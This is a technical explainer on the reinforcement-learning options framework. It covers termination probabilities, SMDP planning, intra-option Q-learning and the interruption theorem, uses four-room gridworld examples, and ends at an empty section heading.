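# The options framework: temporally extended actions, termination probabilities and the control of agent behaviour

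## Options and the policy that chooses among them

The options framework describes behaviour that lasts longer than a single step. It is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. An option is a small self-contained behaviour, such as opening a door, together with rules for when it may start and when it stops. A higher-level rule, called the policy over options, picks which option to run next.

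In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) set out the framework in the form that researchers still use. They had earlier written of "macro-actions", "behaviors", "abstract actions" and "subcontrollers", but chose "option" because they wanted one name for both a muscle twitch and a journey to a distant city. Most of the mathematics below comes from treating the two in the same way. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) defines options with the same three parts and uses the same rule for running them.

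### States, actions and reward

As an example, the agent can be a robot on one floor of a building. The floor is a grid of cells, and walls divide it into four rooms. Each room has two one-cell openings, which Sutton and colleagues call hallways, and each hallway joins two neighbouring rooms. The robot's state is the cell it occupies. At each time step it chooses one of four primitive actions: up, down, left or right. A primitive action lasts exactly one time step. The floor is slippery, so the robot moves in the chosen direction with probability 2/3 and in each of the other three directions with probability 1/9. If a wall is in the way, it stays where it is.

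After each action the robot receives a reward, a number the designer assigns to what just happened. Here the reward is +1 for reaching the goal cell, which ends the task, and 0 otherwise. A policy gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. When the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, as they do here, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP).

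Later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so the agent tries to maximise the expected sum of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. Discounting makes a short route better than a long one when both end in the same reward of +1. Sutton and colleagues set γ = 0.9 on the four-room floor, where the goal cell has value 1. If the robot never slipped, a cell next to the goal would have value 0.9, and a cell ten steps away would have value 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

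The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted reward from that state onward. Values satisfy the Bellman equation, a recursion in which the value of a state equals the expected reward of the next step plus γ times the expected value of the state that follows. An agent that has a model of its surroundings, meaning the transition probabilities and rewards, can solve these equations without acting, which is called planning. An agent without a model has to estimate the values from experience.

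Every action in such an MDP lasts one step, so the robot chooses again in every cell. "Go to the north hallway" cannot be a single action.

### The three parts of an option

An option o is a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩. The initiation set I contains the states in which the agent may start the option. The intra-option policy π selects primitive actions while the option is active. The termination function β gives the probability β(s) that the option stops when the agent arrives in state s. Sutton and colleagues give the example of an option named open-the-door. Its initiation set contains only states in which a door is present. Under its policy, the agent reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it. Its termination function equals 1 once the door is open.

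The starting and stopping rules also limit how much the policy has to cover. For example, a programmer may be able to write a policy for docking a mobile robot with its battery charger only for positions from which the charger is in sight. Those positions become the initiation set, and β equals 1 everywhere outside them and at the charger, so the option also stops if somebody pushes the robot round a corner. For options like this one, it is natural to assume that the option can start in any state where it might continue, so the policy needs to be defined only for states in the initiation set.

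These are Markov options, whose choices depend only on the current state. The 1999 paper also allows semi-Markov options, whose choices may depend on everything that has happened since the option began. An option with a time limit must be semi-Markov, because the robot's position does not show how long it has been trying the knob.

Later work often simplifies the triple. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) assumes that every option is available in every state and notes that most option-discovery algorithms do the same. The survey *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) adds that some methods replace the termination function with a fixed number of steps. Either simplification discards information that a designer might want to keep, such as the fact that docking makes no sense when the charger is out of sight.

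### Running an option to its end

In call-and-return execution, the agent runs each option until that option's termination function stops it, and only then chooses again. Klissarov and colleagues describe this as the most widely used way of running options. The following steps show how it works for a robot with an arm at a closed door.

1. The policy over options looks at the options whose initiation sets contain the present state, perhaps open-the-door and return-to-charger, and draws one according to its probabilities. Suppose it draws open-the-door.
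2. The intra-option policy of open-the-door reads the state and picks a primitive action, a small movement of the gripper towards the knob.
3. The gripper moves, and the robot arrives in a new state.
4. The termination function gives the probability of stopping in that new state. The door is still shut, so β = 0 and the option stays active.
5. The intra-option policy reads the new state and picks the next action. Steps 2 to 4 repeat. If the gripper slips off the knob, the policy sees a state with an empty gripper and grasps again.
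6. The door swings open and β = 1. The option stops, and the policy over options chooses among whatever is available in front of an open door.

The stopping test comes after the action, so every option lasts at least one step. When β is strictly between 0 and 1, the option stops with probability β. For example, if β = 0.4 when the door is open only a crack, the option has a 40% chance of stopping there.

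While open-the-door is active, the robot does not consult the policy over options. It must therefore keep a record of which option is running, which an ordinary policy does not need. Sutton and colleagues point out that an option for picking up an object and an option for putting it down may call for different actions in the same intermediate state. Someone who saw only the state could not predict the next movement. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formalizes this by treating the active option as part of the agent's state, as memory that the agent either keeps or replaces after each new observation.

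### The value of carrying on and the value of choosing again

Two quantities describe what an option is worth. The option value Q(s,o) is the expected discounted reward from following option o from state s until it stops and choosing by the policy over options afterwards. The reselection value V(s) is the expected discounted reward from choosing an option afresh in s. If the policy over options picks option o in state s with probability μ(o|s), then V is the average of the option values under those probabilities:

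V(s) = Σₒ μ(o|s) Q(s,o)

An agent that arrives in a new state s′ with option o still active is in neither situation exactly, because it does not yet have the outcome of the stopping test. With probability 1 − β(s′) it continues and expects Q(s′,o). With probability β(s′) it stops, chooses again and expects V(s′). The value on arrival, U, weighs the two:

U(s′,o) = (1 − β(s′)) Q(s′,o) + β(s′) V(s′)

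Suppose the door has opened by a crack, so that β = 0.4, and two options are available. Carrying on with open-the-door has option value 0.60. Another option, push-through, has option value 0.80. The policy over options picks open-the-door with probability 1/4 and push-through with probability 3/4, which gives V = 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.75. The value on arrival is then

U = 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.36 + 0.30 = 0.66

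U would be 0.60 if the robot were sure to carry on (β = 0) and 0.75 if it were sure to choose again (β = 1), so a higher chance of stopping is better in this state.

The option advantage A(s,o) = Q(s,o) − V(s) expresses that comparison as one number. Here it is 0.60 − 0.75 = −0.15, so the active option is worse than a fresh choice. Substituting A into the formula for U gives U = Q − βA, so raising β increases U where the advantage is negative and decreases it where the advantage is positive. Bacon and colleagues base their method for learning termination functions on this sign. If the policy over options is greedy, always taking the option of highest value, then V(s) is the maximum of the option values, so the advantage is zero for an option with the highest value and negative for every other option.

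The value on arrival also closes the recursion. The value of an option in state s is the reward of its next primitive action plus the discounted value of arriving wherever that action leads:

Q(s,o) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) U(s′,o) ]

where the inner sum runs over the possible next states s′. If the robot's last tug on the door earned no reward and was certain to leave the door open by a crack, the value of open-the-door just before the tug is 0.9 × 0.66, or about 0.59.

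A primitive action is also an option. The action "left" is an option that the robot can start wherever it can move left, whose policy always picks "left", and whose termination function β equals 1 in every state. Setting β = 1 turns U(s′,o) into V(s′), and the recursion becomes the ordinary Bellman equation for a single action. An agent can therefore compare the values of primitive actions and long options directly. The meaning of β varies across texts. In earlier work by Sutton, it was the probability of continuing. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as the probability of finishing but shortly afterwards gives a primitive action β = 0, which contradicts that definition.

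### Macro-actions, goals and mixtures

A classical macro-action resembles an option, but it is a fixed list of primitive actions, such as "right, right, right, up, up", which the agent executes from beginning to end without feedback. Sutton and colleagues build one by combining primitive options in sequence. On the slippery floor, the chance that all five moves go as intended is (2/3)⁵, about 13%, and after the first slip the remaining moves start from the wrong cell. An option's policy chooses each action based on the current state, so a slip delays the robot by a step or two but doesn't change where it is heading.

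A goal-conditioned policy takes a goal as an extra input and acts to reach it. Murphy treats this as a special case of options in which each goal corresponds to one option. That option may start anywhere, has its own reward for similarity to the goal, and stops when the similarity passes a threshold. Other options, such as Murphy's example of driving in a circle, are not defined by a final state. In the related "feudal" designs, a manager network sets goals for a worker network, which often pursues each goal for a fixed number of steps, and only the manager receives the task's reward. Murphy notes that the subgoals are somewhat easier to learn, but that the full system may perform worse than a policy without any hierarchy because every level works towards a local target.

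Other systems keep a library of sub-policies and choose among them anew at every step. Generalized policy improvement, for example, takes whichever action has the highest value under any of several policies. Klissarov and colleagues stress that it has "no initiation set, termination condition, or notion of commitment". With options, the previous choice can persist. If option o was active just before the agent arrived in s′, Bacon and colleagues give the probability that o′ is active there as β(s′) μ(o′|s′), plus an extra 1 − β(s′) if o′ is the same option as o. When β = 1 everywhere, the extra term is zero and the choice in s′ does not depend on the previous option, so the agent does not need to remember it. An agent can therefore have many distinct sub-policies and still lack temporally extended behaviour, which requires some chance of continuing an option without choosing again.

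With hierarchies of abstract machines, the designer writes a partial program that fixes some decisions and leaves others for the agent to learn. For example, the program might require a robot to carry an object to a door after picking it up, but let the robot learn which object to pick up. The stretch between two open decisions works like an option. As Klissarov and colleagues point out, the program also determines the order in which these stretches may follow one another. With a set of options, only the initiation sets restrict the order.

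### A decision problem made of options

A semi-Markov decision process (SMDP) is a decision problem whose actions take variable amounts of time. The central theorem of the 1999 paper applies to any MDP and any fixed set of options defined on it. If the agent chooses only among those options and runs each one until it stops, the problem of choosing each option is an SMDP.

To prove this, we need the four parts of an SMDP: a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state-action pair, an expected discounted reward and a joint distribution over the next state and the time taken to get there. The states are those of the MDP, and the options serve as the actions. The reward and the joint distribution follow from the MDP's transition probabilities and each option's π and β, because what happens during an option does not depend on anything that came before it started.

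The theorem lets a planner summarize an entire option with two quantities. The first is R(s,o), the expected discounted reward that the agent collects while the option runs. The second is P(s,o,s′), a discounted probability of stopping in s′, found by multiplying the chance of stopping there after k steps by γᵏ and adding the results over all k. Suppose an option takes the robot to a hallway in four steps half of the time and in six steps the other half. With γ = 0.9, the discounted probability is 0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.9⁶, or about 0.594. If the hallway has value 0.8 and the robot earns no reward on the way, the option's value is 0.594 × 0.8, or about 0.475. The planner computes this without going through the cells in between.

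Standard planning and learning methods for SMDPs, with their convergence guarantees, therefore carry over to options. Q-learning, which estimates values from experience, needs one small change. It updates an option's value only after the option has stopped, and it matches the discount to the number of steps the option took. The theorem's conditions do limit where it applies. Klissarov and colleagues note that the SMDP description fails when an agent may drop an option partway or blends several options to pick one action. The description also treats each option as an indivisible unit, which Sutton and colleagues thought less interesting than looking inside the option. An option is also a policy within the MDP, and a designer or a learning algorithm can examine and change that policy.

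### Planning in four rooms

Sutton and colleagues tested the benefits of options on the four-room floor, using eight hallway options, two for each room. Each option takes the robot from anywhere in its room to one of the room's two hallways along a shortest path, while keeping the risk of entering the other hallway by accident low. Its termination function is 0 inside the room and 1 outside it, and its initiation set is the room plus the hallway that is not its target.

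The planner used value iteration, which starts with a guess at the value of every state, here 1 for the goal and 0 elsewhere, then repeatedly replaces each state's value with the highest value any available option gives under the current guess. In the first test, the goal was a hallway. With only primitive actions, accurate values spread outward from the goal by one cell per iteration, so most of the floor still had value 0 after two iterations. With only hallway options, values were accurate throughout the rooms next to the goal after one iteration and everywhere after two, when the planner had a complete and optimal policy. Each iteration also took less computation with hallway options, because each state had two available options rather than four primitive actions, and each option had two possible outcomes rather than four.

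Sutton and colleagues say that this result is especially favorable to options because the goal was at a location that some of the options led to. They also gave the planner the eight options and an accurate model of each, so the count of two iterations excludes the work of producing the options and models.

In the next test, the goal was in the middle of a room. Hallway options alone cannot solve this problem because they only carry the robot from hallway to hallway, so the planner was also given the primitive actions. For two iterations, accurate values spread from the goal cell by cell through the primitive actions. Once they reached a hallway, they spread room by room. By the fourth iteration, the values were close to correct over the whole floor. With primitive actions alone, only cells within three steps of the goal would have had non-zero values by then.

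The same pattern appeared when the robot had to learn by exploring, starting in the upper-left corner and choosing at random one time in ten. Whatever the goal, Q-learning with hallway options reached it much sooner than Q-learning without them, even in the first episode. But with the goal inside a room, the robot that had only hallway options did worst in the long run, because the best it could do was go back and forth between hallways until a slip landed it on the goal.

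### Why use options at all

Options cannot raise the maximum reward an agent can obtain. Every option is carried out as a sequence of primitive actions, and in an MDP with finitely many states and actions, some policy that picks a primitive action in each state is already optimal. Sutton and colleagues say that one can do just as well with primitive actions. Adding options to the full set of primitive actions therefore leaves the optimum unchanged, but giving the agent only options may lower it, as happened with the goal inside a room.

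Running options to their end can also lower the total reward, even when the set of options stays the same. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, measured this in a small gridworld where every step gives a reward of −1, so the total reward is minus the expected number of steps. A top-level policy optimised for running each subtask to completion scored −12 when run that way and −11 when allowed to choose again at every step. A policy optimised for choosing again at every step scored −8 when run that way and −14 when it had to finish each subtask. Liu and Jing constructed the example to separate these four cases, so the size of the gaps has no wider meaning. The ordering of −8, −11 and −12, with ties allowed, follows from a theorem that covers every two-level hierarchy with Markov dynamics under mild conditions. They still have the agent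 finish each subtask while it is collecting experience, because this helps it explore.

An agent with unlimited computation and experience would not need options if reward were its only concern. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) observes that this is why options learned purely for reward tend to disappear in the long run. Options are useful when computation or experience is limited. The survey by Klissarov and colleagues lists planning, exploration, credit assignment and transfer among their benefits, along with interpretability, which concerns people more than learning.

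Options help an agent plan because a model of a whole option covers many steps at once, as on the four-room floor. They have a further advantage when the agent has to learn its model, because each use of an imperfect model adds some error, and a plan made of options uses the model fewer times over the same number of steps.

Exploration is the problem of gathering informative experience. A robot that picks primitive actions at random mostly stays near the cell where it started, while one that picks hallway options at random leaves the room every time. This probably explains much of the head start that options gave in the first episode, before there was any experience to learn from.

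Credit assignment means working out which earlier decisions led to a reward. Simple Q-learning passes value back by one decision per update. If the route to the goal takes twenty primitive actions, value from a reward at the end must pass back through twenty decisions, but only three if three options cover the route. The robot can also learn about options without selecting them. A Markov option makes the same choices however it became active, so any step on which the robot does what the option would have done is evidence about that option. In an experiment by Sutton and colleagues, a robot that chose only primitive actions, at random, still learned the values of the hallway options.

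Reuse across tasks is perhaps the strongest reason to use options. Both planning tests used the same eight hallway options and their models, although the goal had moved from a hallway to the middle of a room, so the options and models only had to be produced once. A robot that works on the same floor for a year might face hundreds of goals, and it could reuse the same options for many of them.

These gains all depend on the options suiting the problem. Sutton and colleagues cite work by Hauskrecht and others in which adding multi-step options slowed value iteration, which can happen when the initial value estimates are too high. Klissarov and colleagues warn that discovering a good set of options can take more experience and computation than solving the task directly, so it makes sense mainly for an agent that will reuse the options or can get them from existing data. Their example of a badly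 matched option is another door, which sticks and opens only with an odd push and jiggle. A robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors never had to learn the motor control that doors require, and the skill fails at this door, where a more flexible low-level policy might have succeeded.

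## What a termination probability controls

β(s) is a chance of stopping per step, so a value that looks small for one step can add up to a large chance over a whole option.

### How long an option lasts

Suppose that β has the same value in every state. The option lasts exactly k steps if it continues at the first k − 1 tests and stops at the next one, which has probability (1 − β)ᵏ⁻¹β. The mean duration L follows from a short recursion. The option always takes one step. With probability 1 − β it then carries on, and because β is the same everywhere, the expected time still to come is L again:

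L = 1 + (1 − β)L, so L = 1/β

*Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (Wan, Naik and Sutton, 2021) gives the general form, in which β and L vary with the state. The agent maximises reward per step in a task that never ends, so its model of an option must include how long the option takes.

With β = 0.1, an option lasts 10 steps on average, but run lengths vary widely. One run in ten stops after a single step, about half end by the seventh step, and 12% last longer than 20.

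The recursion also shows that, with a constant β, the expected remaining time does not shrink as the option runs. An option with β = 0.1 that has run for nine steps still has ten steps to go on average, as it had at the start. The hallway options on the four-room floor do get closer to stopping, because each successful move brings the robot nearer to the edge of the room, where the options end.

### Stopping too early and stopping too late

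Take an option that needs 20 steps to do its job. Ideally β is 0 at the 19 states along the way and 1 at the last. Now suppose that a slightly faulty termination function gives 0.05 at each of the 19 intermediate states. The option finishes only if it continues at every one of them:

0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.38

If a fault gives a 20-step option a termination probability β of 0.05 at each intermediate state, the option reaches its end in 38% of runs, and its average run is about 13 steps. With the same fault, a 40-step option would finish in 14% of runs. For the 20-step option to finish in 95% of runs, β would have to be below about 0.003 at each intermediate state.

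The harm from an early stop depends on the policy over options as well as on β. An early stop does no harm if the policy picks the same option again, because a Markov option then continues as if it had not stopped. If the policy reselects the option with probability 3/4, the chance of switching to another option at each state falls from 0.05 to 0.0125, and the chance of reaching the end without a switch rises to about 79%.

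The opposite error is to continue an option after its job is done. Suppose β is only 0.2 in the final state, where it should be 1, and the robot stays in that state. The option then takes 1/0.2 = 5 tests on average to stop. The first test comes with the step that completes the job, so the robot spends an average of four extra steps pulling at a door that is already open. In about one run in nine, it spends ten or more. If γ = 0.9, the delay multiplies the value of whatever comes next by 0.71 on average. This is a simple case of stale persistence, which means keeping an option after it has been completed or has stopped being appropriate.

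The chance of stopping early grows with each state on the route, so a long option needs a very low termination probability β in nearly every state. The time wasted at the end of the route depends only on β in the final state.

### Random stops and time limits

Stopping is deterministic when β is always 0 or 1, as it is for the hallway options. The duration can still vary, because on a slippery floor the robot may need more steps to reach the state where β = 1. Stopping is stochastic when β lies strictly between 0 and 1, so two runs through the same states can end at different times. Harutyunyan, Vrancx and colleagues (2017) combined the two in their experiments in *Learning with Options that Terminate Off-Policy*, where an option always stopped at its goal and had a fixed probability of stopping at every state before that.

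In both cases the option can be Markov. An option with a time limit is semi-Markov unless the state includes the step count. Including it multiplies the number of states by the length of the limit.

Klissarov and colleagues mention a simpler substitute for stopping after H steps, which is to set β = 1/H everywhere. This keeps the option Markov and gives the same expected duration, but the distribution of durations is very different. With a limit of 20, an option that has no other reason to stop lasts exactly 20 steps. With β = 1/20, 40% of runs end within 10 steps and 13% last more than 40. The 20-step job from the last example would always finish under the time limit, but only 38% of the time under the constant β, because 1/20 is the 0.05 used in that example.

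Some current agents built on language models have time limits. In *Humanize MLE Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two such agents take turns at machine learning competitions, working on the same files. They model each agent's session as an option whose single step is one experiment, which consists of writing training code, running it and evaluating the result. A session ends after at most five experiments, and the other agent then takes over with an empty context. They chose this limit using data from sessions that had no limit. Across eleven configurations and 75 competitions, the first five experiments of a session made up 74% of all experiments on average and produced 98% of the measured gains. In a particular session, the limit could still prevent a sixth experiment that would have mattered.

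### Why stopping does not mean success

β = 1 in a state means only that the option ends there. A time limit, for example, can stop an option that has achieved nothing. Sutton and colleagues describe an option that moves a robot arm to a set position. It terminates when the arm is close enough to the target or when something unexpected has moved the arm outside the region where the controller works. The policy over options takes over in both cases, and the stop alone does not show which occurred. On the four-room floor, a hallway option also stops when a slip carries the robot into the wrong hallway. The end of an episode stops whichever option is running.

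Success therefore needs a separate definition, which Sutton and colleagues provide with subgoal values. The designer gives each state where the option always stops a number, g(s), for how desirable it is to stop there. For a hallway option, g is 1 at the target hallway and 0 at the other hallway and everywhere else outside the room. β equals 1 in all of these states, so only g distinguishes a good ending from a bad one. The option's policy can then be trained to maximise reward plus the subgoal value of the state where it stops. In their experiment, a robot that moved at random and received no task reward learned the values needed for all eight hallway options this way.

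The agent must also be right about the state it has stopped in. If a robot misidentifies a shut door as open from its camera images, open-the-door ends with β = 1 and the robot walks into the door. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a dissertation on robots that follow instructions, separates the question of whether actions had their intended effects from whether the robot understood the request. Its skills have conditions for starting and ending, like options, but the learned skills also output predictions of their effects alongside the movements. A planner uses these predictions to track progress and to replan when a skill fails. The predictions also come from a learned model, so they can be wrong in the same way as a learned β, but unlike a stop signal alone, they give an observer a statement about the world to check, such as "the book is on the sofa".

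### Learning an option's value from a single step

β also affects what the agent learns. Q-learning for SMDPs makes one update per completed option, so an option that ran for 20 steps yields one training example. Sutton and colleagues point out that this wastes information, since for a Markov option each of the 20 steps is evidence about its value.

Their alternative, one-step intra-option Q-learning, follows from the recursion for option values, in which Q(s,o) is the average of r + γU(s′,o) over the option's possible actions and their outcomes. The aim here is to learn the values of the best policy over options, which always picks the option of highest value, so the reselection value inside U, the value on arrival, is a maximum:

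U(s′,o) = (1 − β(s′)) Q(s′,o) + β(s′) maxₒ′ Q(s′,o′)

The true values satisfy this recursion exactly, but the agent's estimates at first do not. Without a model, the agent cannot compute the average. It can, however, act once. Suppose that it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in s′, and that a is the action option o would have chosen. Then r + γU(s′,o) is one sample of that average. The update moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards that sample:

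Q(s,o) ← Q(s,o) + α [ r + γU(s′,o) − Q(s,o) ]

In the half-open door example from the previous section, the door in s′ is open by a crack and β = 0.4. Continuing open-the-door is worth 0.60, and the best alternative, push-through, is worth 0.80. The value on arrival is therefore 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.68. (It was 0.66 before, when the policy over options sometimes picked the worse option.) With no reward on the way and γ = 0.9, the sample is 0.612. If the old estimate was 0.50 and α = 0.1, the new estimate is 0.511.

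Of the 0.612, 0.324 comes from continuing and 0.288 from choosing again, and β determines how much each contributes. If the robot later finds that push-through is worth 0.90 instead of 0.80, the sample for open-the-door rises by 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.036. If β had been 0 in s′, the discovery would have had no effect on this update. An option's value can thus depend on the values of other options, but only through states in which it may stop.

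Harutyunyan and colleagues show that if β = 0 everywhere, the agent learns what the option would be worth if it ran forever. If β = 1 everywhere, it learns the value of an ordinary policy that mixes the options' choices by drawing a new option at every step. They contrast β with λ, a standard setting in reinforcement learning that determines how many steps of experience go into each update. Changing λ affects how fast the estimates converge, while changing β also affects which values they converge to.

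### Learning about options that never run

The update requires only that the action match the option's choice. If the robot steps left, it can update every option that would have stepped left in that cell, whichever option was active and even if none was. On a slippery floor, the match depends on the action the robot chose, even if it then slid somewhere else.

This is how the randomly moving robot in the previous section learned the values of hallway options it never selected. Wan and colleagues repeated the test on a version of the floor where the robot returns to the start each time it reaches the goal. The robot chose among the four primitive actions with equal probability for 200,000 steps. A policy that used only the hallway options, and picked them by the learned values, then reached the best possible rate of one reward every 14 steps.

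Models of options can be learned in the same way. In a further experiment by Sutton and colleagues, a robot wandered the floor at random and learned to predict the reward from each hallway option and where the option would stop. The models became accurate significantly faster when they were updated after every step than when they were updated only after an option ended.

Sutton and colleagues prove that the estimates converge, with probability 1, to the optimal value of every option, whichever options the agent runs while it learns. The proof has conditions:

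- The options are Markov.
- Their policies are deterministic, so that it is clear whether an action matches.
- The agent takes every action in every state infinitely often.
- The step size α shrinks over time at a suitable rate, as in ordinary Q-learning, and the agent stores a separate estimate for each pair of state and option.

The central step of the proof bounds the error in U. Whatever β is, U is a weighted average of two estimates, so its error is at most the largest error among all the estimates. The discount then multiplies that error by γ, so the expected target of each update has an error of at most γ times the largest current one.

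Wan and colleagues removed the requirement of deterministic policies. They scale each update by the probability that option o would have chosen the action, divided by the probability that the active option would have chosen it. If o picks "left" half of the time and the active option picks it a quarter of the time, the update is doubled. If o would never pick "left", the ratio is 0 and nothing changes. Their convergence proof is for reward per step instead of discounted reward. It assumes, among other things, that the long-run reward rate does not depend on where the agent starts.

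Options with time limits lose this benefit. They are semi-Markov, so a single step taken during another behaviour is not valid evidence about them. Sutton and colleagues say that a semi-Markov option must, in general, run to completion before the agent can evaluate it.

### The interruption theorem

At every step, an agent that has learned option values can compare Q(s,o), the value of continuing option o in state s, with V(s), the value of choosing again. Under call-and-return execution, the agent follows the option until it terminates according to β, even if Q(s,o) is lower than V(s).

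The interruption theorem, which Sutton and colleagues prove, states what happens if the agent does not wait. It starts from any MDP, any set of options and any fixed policy over options that depends only on the current state. Each option gets a copy with the same initiation set and the same policy. The copy also has the same β, except that β becomes 1 in states where Q(s,o) < V(s). The policy over options picks among the copies with the same probabilities as before. Then:

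1. The new value of every state is at least as high as the old one.
2. It is strictly higher for every state from which the agent has some chance of reaching an interruption.

The rule is to stop an option whenever its advantage, A(s,o), is negative. The advantage was negative at the half-open door under the original policy over options, so under the theorem the agent can set β to 1 there, which raises the value on arrival from 0.66 to 0.75.

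The proof starts with an agent that interrupts only its first option and then returns to its old behaviour. Runs without an interruption are unchanged. In the others, the agent reaches a state s where choosing again is worth more than continuing the option, V(s) > Q(s,o), and it chooses again. Interrupting the first option therefore cannot lower the expected reward. The same argument applies to each later option in turn, and the limit is an agent that interrupts whenever choosing again is worth more, with no step having lowered its expected reward.

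The agent does not have to interrupt an option in every state where it could. If it knows the two values in only some states, it can interrupt in those states and leave the option unchanged elsewhere.

Sutton and colleagues credit Kaelbling with what may have been the first demonstration of the idea, in 1993, before it was proved. *Improved Switching among Temporally Abstract Actions*, an earlier paper by Sutton, Singh, Precup and Ravindran, generalised that work and included a larger application, mission planning for uncrewed aircraft. Wan and colleagues later proved the corresponding theorem for reward per step.

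### Landmarks and a moving mass

Sutton and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two small tasks. In the first, an agent has to cross a flat area from a start to a goal in as few steps as possible. Each step moves it 0.01 units in any direction and gives a reward of −1. Each of seven landmarks, one of them at the goal, has an option that takes the agent straight to it. An option can start anywhere within a certain distance of its landmark, and it stops when the agent arrives.

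If the agent runs every option to its end, the best it can do is travel from landmark to landmark, which takes 600 steps. With interruption it takes 474. On the way to one landmark, the agent enters the circle around the next, finds that heading there directly has a higher value, and turns toward it early. The shortest possible route takes 425 steps, so interruption removed 126 of the 175 unnecessary steps. The rest remain because the agent can still only head straight for some landmark at any moment.

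In the second task, which involves momentum, a mass must move along a line from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One option brings it to rest at position 1. Another brings it to rest at position 2, but can start only beyond position 0.5. Each option stops only when position and velocity are both within 0.0001 of their targets. Without interruption, the mass has to brake almost to a standstill at position 1 and then accelerate again, and the trip takes over 200 steps. With interruption it takes 121, because the agent can switch to the second option while the mass is still moving.

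| Task | Without interruption | With interruption | Best possible with primitive actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 600 steps | 474 steps | 425 steps |
| Moving mass | over 200 steps | 121 steps | not reported |

The extra computation was small in both tasks, since the planner already had to compute the option values to choose among the options. Sutton and colleagues call the improvement nearly free. However, they deliberately put the options' stopping points in awkward places in both tasks. Interruption would have gained little if the landmarks had been along the shortest route. Wan and colleagues also found a gain in a learning experiment on the four-room floor, where the goal was inside a room and only hallway options were available. The robot that could interrupt an option close to the goal earned reward at a higher rate than the one that had to continue to the hallway.

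### When the values are wrong

The theorem assumes that Q and V are the correct values for a fixed policy over a fixed set of options. It also assumes that the reward includes everything that matters. If switching options wears out a motor, or choosing one takes a long computation, the comparison omits these effects unless the reward includes them.

Correct values are the hardest of these conditions to meet, because a learning agent has only estimates. If it interrupts an option that was better than a fresh choice, it loses the difference in value. Li and colleagues show that, for their alternating agents, the session limit changes expected final quality by the expected sum of V − Q over all the sessions it cuts short. The interruption theorem applies when each of those terms is zero or positive. A fixed limit of five experiments applies whatever the sign of V − Q, so it can end a session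 that was about to produce an improvement. The limit helps only if the expected gains from cutting sessions short exceed the expected losses.

A wrong estimate can also make an agent continue an option when it should stop, and this error can last forever. Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, construct an example with one state and two options. The good option gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. The bad option always gives 1/2. The agent tries each option twice, starting with the good one. With probability 1/16, both tries of the good option give 0. The agent then estimates the good option at 0 and the bad one at 1/2, with the bad one active.

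The agent's exploration rule favours options it has seldom tried, so its policy over options would soon select the good one. But the stopping test compares the raw estimates, which are 1/2 for continuing and 0 for switching, so the agent continues with the bad option. It never tries the good option again, so it never corrects its estimate, and it loses 1/4 per step from then on. An agent that chose again at every step would follow its exploration rule and recover, and its total loss would grow only logarithmically with the number of steps.

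Liu and Jing state that this does not contradict the interruption theorem, because two of the theorem's conditions fail. The values are estimates, and the policy over options changes as the agent learns. They also give a case with the opposite result, in which the active option is the best one and the stopping test saves the agent some pointless exploration. Their example rules out a general guarantee for agents that apply the rule while still learning. The landmark task was safer because the planner had good values before the agent set off.

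### Reconsidering at every step

An agent that applies the interruption rule has to decide how often to make the comparison. Klissarov and colleagues use k for the number of steps between comparisons. If k = 1, the agent reconsiders at every step. If k = 5, it may notice up to four steps late that it should switch. If k equals the option's full duration, execution is call-and-return.

Reconsidering at every step removes commitment almost entirely when the policy over options is greedy. Every option except the best then has a negative advantage, so the agent drops it at once and takes the best one. Stopping the best option too would make no difference, because the agent would pick it again or an equally good one. Liu and Jing prove a version of this for learning agents. They show that if the stopping test and the policy over options use the same estimates, and ties count as a reason to stop,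 the agent behaves exactly as it would with β = 1 everywhere, regardless of the β that was learned or designed.

The agent may still look committed to one option. In the landmark task, it heads for the same landmark over many steps because that option keeps the highest value as the agent approaches. This persistence depends on stable value estimates. A robot halfway between two hallways with nearly equal values could step towards one and then back towards the other if small estimation errors changed which value was higher. Harutyunyan and colleagues warn that interruption may keep an agent from following any coherent policy for more than a couple of steps.

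Options are useful even to an agent that never follows one for more than a step. Sutton and colleagues point out that such an agent still compares the values of whole options, which a planner can often find much faster than the values of primitive actions. The landmark agent, for example, could compare seven destinations instead of infinitely many directions of movement.

Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that, for a given set of options and a greedy policy over them, raising β in any state never lowers the values that the agent would eventually learn. When an option ends, the agent can choose the best one available, whereas mid-option it must continue with one that may not be the best. But longer options usually make learning faster, so the β that gives the best final result can slow learning.

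One method uses two termination functions. The agent acts with one that makes options long and learns values for another that makes them short. The method was tested on a grid with the goal in a corner and small penalties along the borders. Each of the four options ran in one direction to the border. An agent that ran them to the end could reach the goal in the fewest steps, but it could not avoid the penalties. Of the methods tested, only the one with two termination functions learned to do better. The results were less clear-cut in a second task, steering a ball around obstacles. Intermediate β for the learned values worked best overall, and β = 1 was slightly ahead only at the end of training.

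The theorem also covers only one round of improvement. After the agent starts to interrupt its options, their values change, and it could apply the rule again to the new values. Mann, Mankowitz and Mannor (2014), in *Time-Regularized Interrupting Options (TRIO)*, give conditions under which repeated use of the rule converges. They also add a term that rewards longer durations. Harutyunyan and colleagues explain this term as a way to keep the resulting options from becoming too short. This problem is worse when the agent also learns the options. Klissarov and colleagues note that with unrestricted interruption, the agent may learn to stop every option after a single step.

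## How an agent learns when to stop an option

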